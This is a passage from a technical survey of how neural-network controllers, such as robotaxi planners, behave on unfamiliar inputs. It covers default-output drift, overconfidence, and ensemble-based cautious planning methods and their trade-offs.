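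0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average reward for abstaining is 0. As images become less familiar, the predicted rewards drift toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the program abstains more often without needing a separate rule for unfamiliar images.

The other way is to train a standard classifier to predict the right class. Its OCS assigns a probability of one tenth to each class and zero to abstaining, because abstaining was never the right answer in training. As images become less like the training data, the classifier's probabilities may spread more evenly across the classes, but it still picks one.

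On four datasets, the reward predictor and the classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. On less familiar images, the reward predictor earned more because it abstained more often, while the classifier almost never abstained. The reward predictor came fairly close to the performance of a program that had used the unfamiliar test images to decide when to abstain. Kang and colleagues think that existing methods of abstaining are probably better than theirs. Their result mainly shows that two programs that perform about equally well on familiar data can behave very differently on unfamiliar data because their networks were trained to predict different things.

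If one class makes up a share p of the training images, always picking it earns an average reward of 5p − 4, which is above zero once p exceeds 80%. The network would then default to that class instead of abstaining.

Driving data look more like this unbalanced case. Suppose, for illustration, that carrying on earns +1 without a crash and −100 with one, while stopping earns 0. If a fraction q of the training examples of carrying on end in a crash, the average reward for carrying on is 1 − 101q, which is negative only if q exceeds about 1%. Recordings of ordinary driving contain far fewer crashes than that, partly because human drivers stop when carrying on looks dangerous. A reward predictor trained on them would therefore drift toward carrying on. Designers could change this default by adding many more failures to the data or raising the penalty for a crash, but either might also make the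 car stop too often in ordinary traffic.

### Straight lines and growing confidence

Some older results seem to contradict this drift toward a constant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple ReLU networks on inputs that move ever further from the origin, the point where every input is zero. If v is the direction of travel and x₀ = t·v is a point far along it, then as t grows

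f(x₀ + h·v) − f(x₀) → βᵥ · h

Here h is a further step in the same direction, and βᵥ is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The output ends up following a straight line, so it grows or falls without limit unless the slope is zero. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared error. In experiments with networks of other widths and depths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight as soon as the inputs left the training range.

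A straight line is the right answer if the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction. It would be wrong for braking distance, which grows with the square of speed if the braking force stays constant. Suppose a network has learned braking distances at speeds up to 50 km/h and continues in a straight line with the slope it had reached there. It would predict that a car at 100 km/h needs three times the distance it needs at 50 km/h, when it actually needs four times the distance, so a car that relied on the network would brake too late. This example is a deduction from the theorem, not a reported test.

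The same straight lines make classifiers overconfident. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between them. In a ReLU network, every score is eventually a linear function of the input. As the input grows, the gaps between the scores grow too, and the probability of one class approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this under a mild condition on the weights. For almost any input x and any small positive number ε, there is some factor α such that the network assigns one class a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input αx.

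Designers can't fix this by rejecting low-confidence inputs, because the network is very confident on the inputs that cause the problem. Rescaling the probabilities after training does not help either.

Newer activation functions don't necessarily avoid the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that is standard in transformers. They trained a small network on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the right answer for both is 40,000. When they repeated the test with networks of different widths, 14 of 15 diverged in both directions.

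### Whether the findings conflict

A toy network with a single ReLU unit can produce both kinds of behaviour:

output = b + w · max(0, v·x)

The product v·x grows with the size of the input x and with how closely x matches v, the pattern the unit responds to. Suppose the bias b is 2 and a familiar input adds 4, for an output of 6. A strange input of the same size that matches the pattern only an eighth as well adds 0.5, so the output is 2.5, close to the bias. But if the familiar input becomes ten times as large, it adds 40 and the output is 42. An adversarial input could also move the output away from the bias by matching the pattern even better than a familiar input does.

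The findings mostly describe different ways of leaving the training data. The theorems of Xu and colleagues and Hein and colleagues concern inputs that keep growing. Kang and colleagues experimented mostly on images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, and their theory also assumes inputs of limited size. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed range keeps their theorem from applying directly to images, although they still constructed images that received high confidence.

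Rocha and colleagues also think that both sets of results are correct under their own conditions, and they name three differences. Softmax keeps a classifier's outputs between 0 and 1. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep internal signals at a standard size. When inputs consist of thousands of numbers, as images do, an unfamiliar input is likely to weaken the signal until little more than the biases remains. None of these limits applies to a network that takes in a few numbers, has no normalisation and returns an unrestricted number.

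The last of these differences seems the most important. Kang and colleagues saw the drift with squared error, which involves no softmax, and saw internal signals shrink in networks without normalisation as well. Softmax keeps each probability between 0 and 1, but this cannot prevent the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues describe, where the wrong class gets a probability of almost 1.

Keeping an output within limits is also not enough to make it cautious. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows theoretically that, in infinitely wide networks, one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In experiments with small real networks, the outputs of those without the layer continued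 the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

The practical worry in that paper is that a robot arm's network could respond with an extreme voltage when the camera image is brighter than in training. The bound rules out an unlimited voltage, but it grows with the number of training examples and could be far above what the arm can safely take. The output can also level off at the wrong value. Rocha and colleagues trained another network, with a bounded activation function, on y = x² between −3 and 3. Its output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The average correct answer over the training range is 3, so neither value is close to the OCS.

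A robotaxi may show both kinds of behaviour. Its camera images have a fixed range of brightness, so a strange scene could push the outputs toward the default, which is an average action. Its planner may also take in speeds and distances as plain numbers, which can go beyond anything in the training data, so an unusual speed could produce a badly extrapolated action.

Rocha and colleagues add that the drift to a constant is in some ways more dangerous, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. In a car, a simple limit can catch a steering command of 300 degrees but not a command to drive straight ahead.

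### Building in a chosen default

Designers don't have to accept whatever default ordinary training produces. Hein and colleagues point to an older kind of model, the radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ · exp(−γ ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here fₖ is the score for class k, xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ sets the height of its bump, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all classes get nearly the same probability. The paper gives a distance beyond which this is guaranteed, and describes obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

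One partial remedy is to retrain ordinary image classifiers with noise images making up half of each batch, and to penalise the networks for being confident about the noise. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and penalises confidence on that one. In experiments, confidence fell on the noise and also on unrelated real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. This does not guarantee low confidence on every strange image.

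In *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), robots first imitate expert demonstrations and then improve by trial and error, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. Far from the demonstrations, an ordinary network's imitated policy may prescribe an arbitrary action, and the penalty then holds the robot to it. The researchers therefore build in a default, intended to make the policy follow the experts near the demonstrations and choose at random from the full range of actions everywhere else.

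They get this from stationary features. A feature is a number that the network computes from the robot's state s, and φ(s) is the list of all of them. Features are stationary if the overlap between φ(s) and φ(s′) depends only on how far apart the two states are. The last layer combines the features with random weights that have mean μ and covariance Σ, which gives an action signal z with

mean of z = μᵀφ(s)  
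variance of z = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s)

Before training, the weights have a mean of zero and equal variances, so every state has the same broad distribution of actions. Training changes the distribution in states whose features overlap with those of the demonstrations. Distant states have almost no overlap, so they keep roughly their initial distribution.

The researchers tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or stacking blocks. Replacing the stationary policy with a standard network made training clearly worse on six of them. But these tests measured how well the robots learned, and the random default was there to help them explore, so the experiments don't show whether that default would limit damage in an emergency.

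The return to the default is also only approximate, because the method uses a finite set of random periodic functions and would need infinitely many to be exact. It also applies these functions to the output of an ordinary network, not to the state itself. If that network produces nearly the same output for a dangerous new state as for a familiar one, the policy will presumably act as it would in the familiar one.

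Acting at random helps a simulated arm learn to stack blocks, but it would be a dangerous default for a robotaxi. In principle, designers could centre the starting distribution on gentle braking instead. The car could then fall back on braking without a separate measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble. Palenicek and colleagues did not test such a default.

### Setting the default through difficult examples

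Many recent systems start from a model already trained on a broad collection of data. Designers then finetune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that such a model's default response depends mainly on a small part of the finetuning data, the examples that the original model knew little about.

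Their explanation is that a model can connect a familiar question to its answer with knowledge it already has. For an unfamiliar one it lacks that knowledge, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning which kind of answer usually goes with such questions. The best blind guess is

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples only

Here P is a distribution over answers and sᵢ is the target or reward for example i. The formula is almost the same as the OCS formula, but without the familiar examples.

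The researchers tested this on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the original model answered it. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar questions in the finetuning data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C. When the finetuned model was given new unfamiliar questions, its answers approached an even split between B and C.

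One trivia experiment replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions in the finetuning data with "I don't know". The finetuned model then gave mostly correct answers to familiar questions and said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. A control experiment attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, and the resulting model said "I don't know" just as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So the label works as a cautious default only if it is attached to the unfamiliar questions.

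Rewards have a similar effect. In another experiment, the model earned +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then has an average reward of

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also carried a penalty of 3, which made guessing the better choice, and increasingly abstained when abstaining carried no penalty.

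The same approach helped with longer texts. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how factual an answer was. They made it conservative by training it on answers from the same base model, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics and so had low rewards. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after ordinary finetuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with a standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots of books and films, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%.

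If this also holds for controllers, it would solve part of the problem with driving data. Even if carrying on were right in 99% of the recordings, designers could keep it from becoming the default by finding the moments that the original model handled worst and labelling them with a cautious manoeuvre. But the experiments involved only text, and the test questions came from the same sources as the finetuning questions. Kang and colleagues also leave open what a model does when an input is partly familiar, which is probably more common on the road.

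### When the default has to be an action

A moving car has no safe equivalent of answering "I don't know" to a trivia question. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left around it and half steered 10 degrees right. Under squared error, the best single output is the average, 0 degrees, which points the car straight at the obstacle. This example is a deduction from the formula, not a reported crash, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the averaging of distinct strategies among the problems of imitation learning.

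A driving network can average left and right turns even when the obstacle is familiar. Far from the data, the drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) would average over every recording, so left and right turns would largely cancel out and the car would go straight on at roughly the average speed. If the car had slowed to 15 km/h in a snowstorm and the recordings averaged 40 km/h, the drift would make it speed up. Predicting the average keeps the expected error low, but acting on that prediction can be dangerous.

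Designers could have the network output a probability for each manoeuvre instead of a single angle. This would solve the problem of the two swerves, because the car could pick one. But the OCS would then be the frequency of each manoeuvre in the recordings, and drivers go straight on far more often than they swerve or brake hard.

Even if designers manage to make braking the default, the OCS is by definition the same in every situation, and braking to a stop would be a poor response in the middle lane of the Wuhan ring road, for example. A robot arm that freezes is usually harmless, but not if it is pressing on someone's hand.

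A somewhat strange input may produce a mixture of the learned response and the default. If the learned response is a 10-degree swerve and the default is to brake in a straight line, an even mixture is a 5-degree swerve with half the braking, and the car might hit an obstacle that either response alone would have avoided. A network that predicts rewards avoids this problem because the car selects one whole manoeuvre.

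There is also little evidence about what happens over many steps. Kang and colleagues tested single decisions and left imitation learning and other multi-step methods to future work. Over many steps, the default affects which situations the controller meets next. A default that slows the car gives it more time and may keep the scene from changing much, while one that keeps the car moving may carry it further from its training data, where the same default continues to apply.

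Finally, a cautious default takes effect only if the input weakens the network's internal signals, and a dangerous situation can look ordinary. The vehicle that TransFuser++ detected but did not plan to brake for is an example. Vehicles on roads are common in driving data, so there is little reason to expect the signals to have weakened.

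## Learning caution from uncertainty

The least harmful response varies by situation, so a fixed default output can't always match it. Designers can instead let the controller work out a cautious action for the situation it is in. They train many models that all fit the training data, and the controller picks an action that does tolerably well even under the models that predict the worst outcomes. A driving controller, for example, can discover that slowing down is safe without being told in advance, if the models agree about what slowing down leads to and disagree about driving on.

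### Planning for the worst models

Suppose a robotaxi comes upon an object that appears nowhere in its recordings. It has four models that predict the reward for each action, all equally accurate on the recordings. Three of them treat the object as harmless, and the fourth predicts a crash. (The numbers are invented.)

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
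| Drive on | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

On average, the predictions for driving on are twice as good as those for slowing. But a controller that uses only the worst prediction for each action slows down, because that prediction is −3 for driving on and 0 for slowing.

Designers who want something in between can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance:

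CVaR_α(a) = average of the lowest share α of the predicted rewards for action a

If α is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. With α at one half, the robotaxi averages the two lowest predictions for each action, which gives 0 for driving on and 0.5 for slowing, so it slows. With α at three quarters, the averages are 1 and about 0.67, so it drives on. The robotaxi switches from slowing to driving on at α = 0.625. The data can't determine whether α should be above or below that value, so the designers have to decide how cautious they want the car to be.

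The k-of-N measure is a close relative that suits large collections of models. The controller draws N models at random, scores its policy π under each, and averages the k lowest scores:

k-of-N value of π = E [ (v₍₁₎ + … + v₍ₖ₎) / k ]

Here v₍₁₎ is the lowest of the N scores, v₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest, and E is an average over the random draws. A 1-of-20 policy is very cautious, while a 20-of-20 policy optimizes the ordinary average. For large N, the measure comes close to CVaR with α = k/N.

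Suppose a quarter of a large collection of models predicts the crash, and the robotaxi uses 1-of-2. The chance that neither of the two models it draws predicts the crash is 0.75², or about 56%. Driving on is then worth 0.56 × 3 + 0.44 × (−3), or about 0.4, and slowing is worth about 0.56, so the car slows down even at this mild setting.

### A program that learns to ask for help

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether this could produce caution without any instructions about safety. In their first task, a program sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. The program knows the actions only by number. After training on 60,000 digits, it has to respond to pictures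 of clothing and letters.

The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards, each from a different random start and with the digits in a different order. They then built the policy in 100 rounds. In each round they drew up to 20 networks, found the k networks that predicted the lowest rewards for the current policy, and adjusted the policy to raise those predicted rewards.

A program that relied on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images, which is surprising if networks drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) on unfamiliar inputs. In training, naming any given digit earned an average reward of about 0.1 and asking for help earned 0.25, so a network that had drifted all the way to the OCS would always ask. But the program names a digit if even one of the ten digit predictions stays above 0.25.

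The 1-of-20 policy chose the help action on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters when it handled each image separately. The reward for the help action had been the same for every training image, so all the networks predicted about 0.25 for it on any image. Their predictions differed for the reward for naming a digit when shown a picture of a boot, and for each digit some of them predicted a very low reward.

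When the researchers used the program to find a single policy for all the clothing images, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on only 29% of them. Here, the worst network is the one with the lowest average score over all 10,000 images. A network that predicts a low reward for one boot may predict a high reward for the next, so averaging hides much of the disagreement between networks. The 89% figure is more relevant to an emergency, which is a single situation, but a controller would have to work out its policy during the emergency to benefit.

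In a second task, the cautious action was less obvious. There was no help action, naming digit a correctly earned a + 1, and naming it wrongly cost (a + 2)/9. A blind guess at any digit then has an expected reward of

0.1(a + 1) − 0.9(a + 2)/9 = −0.1

All guesses are equally good on average, but the penalty for a wrong 9 is about 1.2, while the penalty for a wrong 0 is only about 0.2. When shown clothing, the more cautious policies chose lower digits.

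A third task added a help action that gave a reward of 0.05 when a signal in the input showed that help was available, and about −1.2 when it wasn't. On clothing, the cautious policies asked for help much more often than the other policies when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low digits instead. A single default output can't adapt to whether help is available. A robotaxi needs to adapt similarly because there isn't always a hard shoulder to pull onto.

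This caution lowered accuracy on familiar images. When it could ask for help and judged each image alone, the 1-of-20 policy named 84% of ordinary test digits correctly and asked for help on about 10%. A policy that used the plain average named 99% correctly.

Caution also depended on having enough data. In a version of the first task with slightly noisy rewards, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on just 1% of the digits, and a lower k no longer made the program more cautious. The networks had seen too little to learn that asking for help always earns about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was even stronger than with all of them. So the models need enough data to predict the safe action's reward accurately. If hard braking is rare in a robotaxi's recordings, its models' predictions about braking may differ as much as their predictions about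 the obstacle.

The last experiment was a small driving game on a grid, with a two-lane road between two ditches. The car earned 1 point for each space it advanced, lost 2 for each ditch space it crossed, and lost twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. It could see two spaces ahead but move up to three per step, so at full speed it could hit an obstacle it had not yet seen. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When the researchers put them on the road, policies based on the average almost always kept driving at full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. They could do this because some of the networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles in a ditch to obstacles on the road.

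These policies were uncertain only about rewards. The researchers gave them an exact model of how each action would change the world, which a car on ice does not have. The method also stored a separate entry for every possible state.

### What the designer forgot

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, the models disagree because the training data leave gaps. A robot can also be uncertain about what its designer meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and not rely on it elsewhere. They model the designer as

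P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β · E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here w* is the vector of true weights on features such as terrain types, and w̃ is the vector of weights the designer wrote down. ξ is the path the robot would take in the training world if it followed w̃, φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along that path, and β measures how competent the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of w* from w̃.

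Suppose the designer tested the robot only on maps of dirt and grass. The weight on lava had no effect on any path there, so a large reward for lava and a large penalty for it explain the designer's choice equally well. A robot that samples many possible weights and plans for the worst of them avoids lava without being told anything about it.

The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label, and it had no built-in lava detector. Robots that planned for the worst-case reward weights entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label a lava cell as a target.

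The robot was also substantially more reliable when it could pick different worst weights at each step than when it used one set for the whole path. The gap between 89% and 29% in the clothing test has a similar cause, since there too a single worst case had to cover many situations at once.

Worst-case planning has another difficulty that averaging over reward functions avoids. Rewards are relative, so their zero point is arbitrary, but the choice of zero can change which action has the best worst case. If every possible reward function gives one action exactly 0, the robot picks that action unless another scores higher under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Giving the robot's starting position a value of zero makes the robot stay there when it is very uncertain, which would be dangerous on a ring road. Comparing each path with what the robot would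 typically have met in training worked best, probably because the test maps still resembled the training map. As with counterfactual harm, the designers have to choose a baseline before they can use the method to identify cautious actions.

Two follow-ups address practical problems. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) learns terrain preferences from human demonstrations and produces a single cautious reward function at the end of training, so the robot doesn't have to plan with many reward functions at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with asking the designer questions.

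### Driving plans that every model accepts

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied the worst-case rule to imitation. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains an ensemble in which each model k estimates qₖ(y | x), the probability density that an expert in scene x would drive along path y. Leaving out a term for reaching the destination, the car follows

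y* = the y that maximises minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

A path scores well only if every model in the ensemble considers it plausible for an expert. The researchers compared this rule with a single model, with the average over the ensemble, and with an optimistic rule that uses the highest score. All of them learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. The tests came from CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks that the researchers designed to be unlike the training town. The share of trips completed without an infraction was:

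| Scenes | Single model | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

Most of the improvement came from combining several models rather than from the choice of rule for combining them. The worst-case rule did better than averaging on turns and roundabouts and worse on hills and in the busy town, but these differences could easily be noise given the margins of error. An optimistic rule was clearly a mistake on roundabouts. Even the worst-case rule failed on more than half of the roundabout trips, so the resulting driving is hard to call safe.

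The researchers also tried a planner that chose from 64 typical manoeuvres taken from the training data. It ran 20 times faster and performed just as well on familiar scenes, but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. A pessimistic planner can only pick the best of its candidate plans, and a list drawn from ordinary driving may not include the right plan for an emergency.

The scores also measure resemblance to expert driving, not harm, so every model may rate a lane change highly even where an obstacle fills both lanes. However, disagreement within the ensemble was a useful indicator of a coming crash, whereas a single model's own score was not. Filos and colleagues found this by collecting 50 crashes for each method and looking at the uncertainty four seconds before each one.

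### Unfamiliar vehicles and slippery corners

A driver in a rental car starts slowly because she doesn't yet know how it brakes or how wide it is. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung et al., 2020) uses this example to motivate a method called CARL. The method trains an ensemble of models to predict how the world responds to actions, using many simulated versions of a task with different physical properties. In a new version of the task, the controller plans cautiously while it updates the ensemble with what it observes.

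They tested two kinds of caution. One ranks each plan by the average of the lower half of its predicted rewards, which amounts to CVaR with α at one half. The other keeps the ordinary average reward R(A) of plan A and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

score(A) = R(A) − λ · g(A)

At each step of the plan, the method calculates the share of models in the ensemble that predict a catastrophe with a probability above a set threshold. The penalty g(A) is the sum of these shares, and λ sets its weight.

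In a simulated driving task, the car had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. Training covered car widths from 0.05 to 0.1, and the widest test car measured 0.2. At that width, only the controller with the catastrophe penalty got the car round the corner. In one comparison on a narrower car, still wider than any in training, the cautious controller drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while a controller using the same models without caution clipped the corner.

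Caution about low rewards worked less well. In a test with a simulated running robot that had lost the use of its front foot, the controller with the catastrophe penalty earned rewards of around 1,400. A controller using the same kind of models without any caution earned nearly 1,200, and the one that tried to avoid low rewards earned about 750. When a robot hand had to rotate balls larger than those in training, the controller that tried to avoid low rewards dropped them more often than the incautious one. This may be because a plan can earn a low reward without doing damage, for example when the robot runs slowly, so avoiding low rewards is not a reliable way to avoid harm.

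The catastrophe penalty requires designers to label catastrophes during training, which is the kind of safety information that Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted to do without. The controller also has to learn from many simulated failures. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, nearly every method failed in almost every attempt once the pole was about twice as long as any in training, and caution only delayed the fall.

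### Newer methods and real robots

Since 2025, researchers have mostly kept the idea of planning for bad cases while removing practical limits. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) extends k-of-N caution to controllers that use neural networks instead of a table of every state. Its example is a robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid, a task with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but sees these rewards only some of the time. A network fills in the missing rewards and sometimes applies a familiar reward where it is wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that caution reduces the resulting bad behaviour, though still only in a grid world.

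*SPiDR*, by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a robotaxi's problem, because it aims to keep a real robot safe from its first moment outside the simulator. Training uses many simulations with different physical properties, such as friction. For each state s and action a, the method asks n of these simulations to predict the next state and adds up how much the predictions vary:

v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ)

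Here sᵢⱼ is the j-th number in simulation i's prediction, such as the height of the robot's body. The method then adds λ · v(s, a) to the safety cost of the action, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a fixed limit. In a run with a four-legged robot, the predictions varied most when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

As and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so in the real world, provided the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the gap between the two. Nobody can measure that gap before the robot has run in the real world. They argue that disagreement can stand in for it, but this assumes that the gap is limited and λ is suitable. The guarantee also applies to the expected total, so a single trial can still exceed the budget. In encouraging experiments on two kinds of real robot, the method met its safety limits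 without real-world practice and did at least as well at the task as ordinary training with varied simulations.

Researchers can also use disagreement within an ensemble to decide whether to deploy a controller at all. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), researchers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on a real four-legged robot and measured how much an ensemble's value estimates varied on those recordings. A new policy, trained in simulation with the robot's mass changed by up to 1 kg, walked steadily there, but the variation exceeded the limit, so the researchers didn't deploy it. After training over a wider range of variation, a policy passed the check, and they ran it for 60 seconds on each of three surfaces. Because a rejected policy never runs on the robot, this kind of check can't show whether it would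 have fallen.

### Harms that too few models predict

All these methods work only if at least some models predict the harm. In the robotaxi example, let p be the share of models that predict a crash, with the same rewards as before. A controller that uses the average slows down only if p is above 40%, while a 1-of-20 controller slows down if p is above about 2.5%. But if only one model in 2,000 predicts the crash, a draw of 20 models will include it about 1% of the time, and the 1-of-20 controller drives on, as the averaging controller does. If no model predicts the crash, even planning for the worst case among all the models doesn't help.

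Designers can improve the odds by giving the models experience of similar harm elsewhere. The car in the grid game had hit obstacles in ditches, and CARL's car had touched the edge of the road in simulation. Designers can also produce disagreement deliberately instead of relying on random starts. In *SPiDR*, they give the simulations different physical properties, so the simulations are likely to disagree wherever those properties matter. This doesn't help with a property that nobody thought to vary. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) notes that varied simulations provide too little information when the real environment is very different from all of them.

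Mistakes that all the models share are harder to fix. In the test with letters, the 1-of-20 policy failed to ask for help mainly on letters that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". Reading an "o" as a zero is understandable, but the same kind of mistake would have much worse consequences if every model took a white lorry for open sky.

If each network's output drifts toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) as inputs become less like the training data, as Kang and colleagues found, networks trained on the same data should all drift toward the same value. Their disagreement would then shrink, making the controller less cautious on the inputs its training covered least. This is an inference from their results, and it doesn't always happen, since the networks still disagreed enough on the clothing images to produce caution. A designer would have to check how far it holds for each system.

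Errors made before the ensemble receives its input can also prevent its models from disagreeing. The Cruise robotaxi wrongly classified its collision as a side impact before it chose to pull over. If an ensemble had received only that label, all its models would have been judging the wrong kind of collision. If they had received the camera images, some of them might have disagreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their method worked better on raw measurements than on classified terrain, though partly for other reasons. Mohammedalamen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to human judgement and safety planning, which seems right given how much depends on what the models happen to have learned.

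### The cost of too much caution

With enough models, some will predict harm from almost anything. Suppose 1% of a car's models wrongly predict a crash on an ordinary clear road. A draw of 20 models then includes at least one such model about 18% of the time, and a controller that judges each action by the worst prediction from 2,000 models will practically always find one. If all the models predict that standing still is harmless, that controller never leaves the kerb. It may also stop in the middle lane of a motorway if the training data contain nothing about being hit from behind. This kind of caution favours actions for which the models make similar predictions, which are not always the least harmful actions.

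A single bad model can also make the controller reckless. Suppose a fifth model in the table gives slowing a reward of −4, because it wrongly predicts a collision from behind, and driving on a reward of 3. The worst case is now −4 for slowing and −3 for driving on, so the car drives on toward the object.

The usual reply is to use a less pessimistic measure. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR when the ensemble might include a model that is pessimistic for no good reason. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises a method that takes the lowest of several value estimates. Its version builds a set of plausible values for the actions in each state and plans for the worst case within that set, so designers can adjust the pessimism by changing how they build the set. Neither measure removes the trade-off, because a setting that ignores one model's unfounded pessimism will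 also ignore a correct warning that only one model gives.

Another response is to apply caution only where it is needed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards according to how uncertain they are in each situation, and criticises an earlier method for applying the same pessimism everywhere. As and colleagues also make their penalty depend on the situation, but acknowledge that a robot may still avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. *ZEST* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots athletic movements, limits the random changes in its training simulations because too much variation can make a policy "overly conservative or aggressive".

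Some researchers drop pessimism. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to choose among the actions that are best under different reward functions, in proportion to how likely each function is. When the researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems with an ensemble of unreliable judges, the method was more robust to the noise than pessimistic methods were. A wrong answer does little damage there, so trying several approaches makes sense. In the example with four models, the same rule would have the robotaxi drive on toward the unknown object three times out of four.

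A controller can also become less cautious as it learns. CARL's predictions become more certain with experience, and it drives less hesitantly. This works when the controller has time to learn, as in a rental car that someone keeps for a week. But the robotaxi has only a second or two to respond when a lorry sheds its load, so its designers have to set the degree of caution before the trip begins.

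## Training on rehearsed emergencies and the limits of generalisation

Designers can also train a controller on emergencies before it goes on the road. They do this mostly in simulation, because real emergencies are rare and nobody can safely stage thousands of them. This training can teach the controller good responses to the emergencies it includes. The controller's response to other emergencies depends on which features of the training runs it learned to rely on, and a high training score doesn't show which features those are.

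### How designers rehearse emergencies

The most common method is domain randomisation. Before each practice run, the simulator draws the conditions at random, such as the friction of the road or the positions of other vehicles. Let θ be one set of conditions, Λ the distribution that the simulator draws from, and V(π; θ) the expected total reward of policy π under θ. The aim is then to

maximise E over θ from Λ of [ V(π; θ) ]

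Random draws seldom produce a near-crash, so designers also search for scenarios that cause failures. A search program typically runs the driving software in a simulated scene, changes the scene, and keeps the changes that bring the software closer to failing. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) used a search tool called DriveFuzz, and 169 of its 1,000 runs set off at least one automatic failure check. The failures included 150 red-light violations and 76 lane departures, but only 23 collisions. A controller that practised on them in those proportions would learn mostly about red lights. The checks also aren't fully reliable, as a manual audit contradicted the recorded failure types in 13 of the 169 cases and was inconclusive in 19.

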